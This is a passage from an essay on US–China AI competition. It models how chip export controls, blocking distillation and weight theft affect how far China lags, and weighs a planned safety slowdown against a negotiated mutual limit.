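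Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Without them, American companies' advantage would have been smaller by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. For a leading laboratory, that would cut the compute ratio from 3.5 to between 1.3 and 2.7, and the research speed advantage from 1.9 to between 1.1 and 1.7. The laboratory would then have to work at 60–90% of full speed to hold its lead. The compute case for pacing therefore depends on the controls staying in force, which may be the best safety argument for them.

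The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. It can test Chinese models only after their release, and a single model's score can be uncertain by two or three months of progress. If it tried to use its whole lead, it might not notice in time that the lead was gone. Keeping three months of an eight-month lead in reserve would leave five to use, which would give ten extra months at h = 0.5.

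### Combining the three policies

The routes to catching up can partly substitute for one another, so a policy's effect depends on which other policies are in place. The formula relating compute to lag illustrates this, assuming the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year.

Suppose a follower would lag the leader by four months without any policy, and that distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 1.5. If chip controls halve the follower's compute, that alone would add 2.6 months to the lag. But the shortage makes a stronger model's answers more valuable, so the follower puts more effort into distillation and raises the factor from 1.5 to 2. This shortens the lag by 1.1 months, so the controls add only 1.5 months overall.

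Blocking distillation alone also adds 1.5 months, since it removes the 1.5-fold saving. Doing both adds 4.1 months, more than the 3.1-month sum of the separate effects, because the follower can no longer make up for missing chips by training on a rival model's answers. The last column assumes that once a year the follower steals the leader's newest model and can run it but can't improve it.

| Policies in force | Lag without theft (months) | Average lag with one theft a year (months) |
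|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Chip controls only | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Distillation block only | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Both | 8.1 | 5.4 |

If model weights are stolen every year, the combined gain falls from 4.1 months to about two. Closing the other routes also makes theft more attractive, so a government that tightens chip controls and blocks distillation should expect more attempts. On these assumptions, weak security does the most damage when the other two policies work well.

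The 8.1 months are close to Ahmed's upper estimate of nine months for how far Chinese models might trail under both chip controls and a distillation crackdown. Both figures are guesses about the future. 祁, describing the same mechanism from the Chinese side, writes that American companies are trying to reduce the spread of their capabilities, which forces followers to rely on their own models, compute and data and on original training methods.

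Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the year 2028 compares two scenarios. In the favourable one, the United States tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies. In the unfavourable one, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up to the frontier. Because the policies change together, the comparison can't show what each one contributes. The paper appeared on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, 2026), so Anthropic probably wrote it partly to influence US policy.

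A planned slowdown gives thieves more time. If the chance of a successful theft is 30% a year, the chance of at least one during a 32-month slowdown is about 61%. If the yearly chance is cut to 10%, the chance over the same period falls to about 25%. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) concludes that laboratories should secure themselves against state hackers before they build an AI that can do research better than people.

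A slowdown is also a good time for security work that hampers research, because a company that has already agreed to go more slowly loses less by doing it.

### Arguments against relying on a lead

The policies give American companies time, but none of them obliges those companies to slow down. Instead of working on safety, a company may use the extra months to develop AI faster and extend its lead, or to win customers. Public opinion might push companies towards caution. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. But a firm that slows down by itself can lose business to American rivals within weeks, whatever happens in China.

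In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

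These are fair questions about the goal, but the case for pacing requires only enough of a lead for a careful developer to test a model without losing its position, not dominance. Bauschard's last question is an argument for using that lead to work on alignment.

Seeking a lead may also make the rivalry worse. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers see the competition as zero-sum and think that whoever first builds human-level AI will win. If Beijing concludes that Washington means to use a lead against it, it has more reason to steal, pool its chips, and refuse any slowdown. In the model, the policies that lengthen L could raise h.

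Phenomenal World (2025), an online magazine of political economy, judges the Biden administration's chip restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", which includes working hard to catch up in chip production, where China is far behind. Chinese factories may make up for the lost chips in the 2030s, so the controls are more useful if the period of danger is short.

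The value of chip export controls depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes this argument for selling China better chips. If AI far beyond human ability were only a few years away, delaying China might let American companies get there first. Otherwise, the controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

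The reasoning is sound, but Brookings supported it in February with the claim that AI progress had stalled. METR's November figures suggest the opposite, with time horizons doubling about twice as fast as METR estimated in 2025. If the Brookings argument is right, the controls now deserve more weight than Brookings gave them.

A Lawfare article criticizes the policy of denial more broadly. It rejects as fallacies the ideas that the United States will stay ahead by reserving its best models for itself and that it can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't. The second criticism fits the pacing calculations fairly well. Even against a follower that developed its models entirely on its own, an eight-month lead would allow eight extra months of safety work. Testing requirements that delayed each model by a few weeks would use only part of that time.

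A negotiated limit could provide far more time than denial. If both countries ran their research at half speed for three years, each would make 18 months of progress and gain 18 extra months. The American lead in capability would stay the same, but it would double in months because Chinese developers would need twice as long to cover the same ground. Ten years at half speed would give five extra years, far more than any estimate for the three policies.

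Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its paper that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety when it has defended its compute advantage.

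Both positions hold that pressure helps, but they differ on what the United States would have to give up. Salib expects China to refuse an equal slowdown because it would preserve the gap. Terms that let China catch up would look much like an unmatched American slowdown, except that once the gap closed, both governments could hold the same limit without fear of falling behind. If the United States ran at half speed and China at three-quarters, an eight-month lead would close in 32 months. The United States could also offer to relax the chip controls, but Chinese laboratories would then be able to speed up more quickly if the agreement failed.

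josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work and surveys ways for each country to check that the other is keeping to an agreement. The modest training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest how hard the checking could be, since inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could miss a run of that size.
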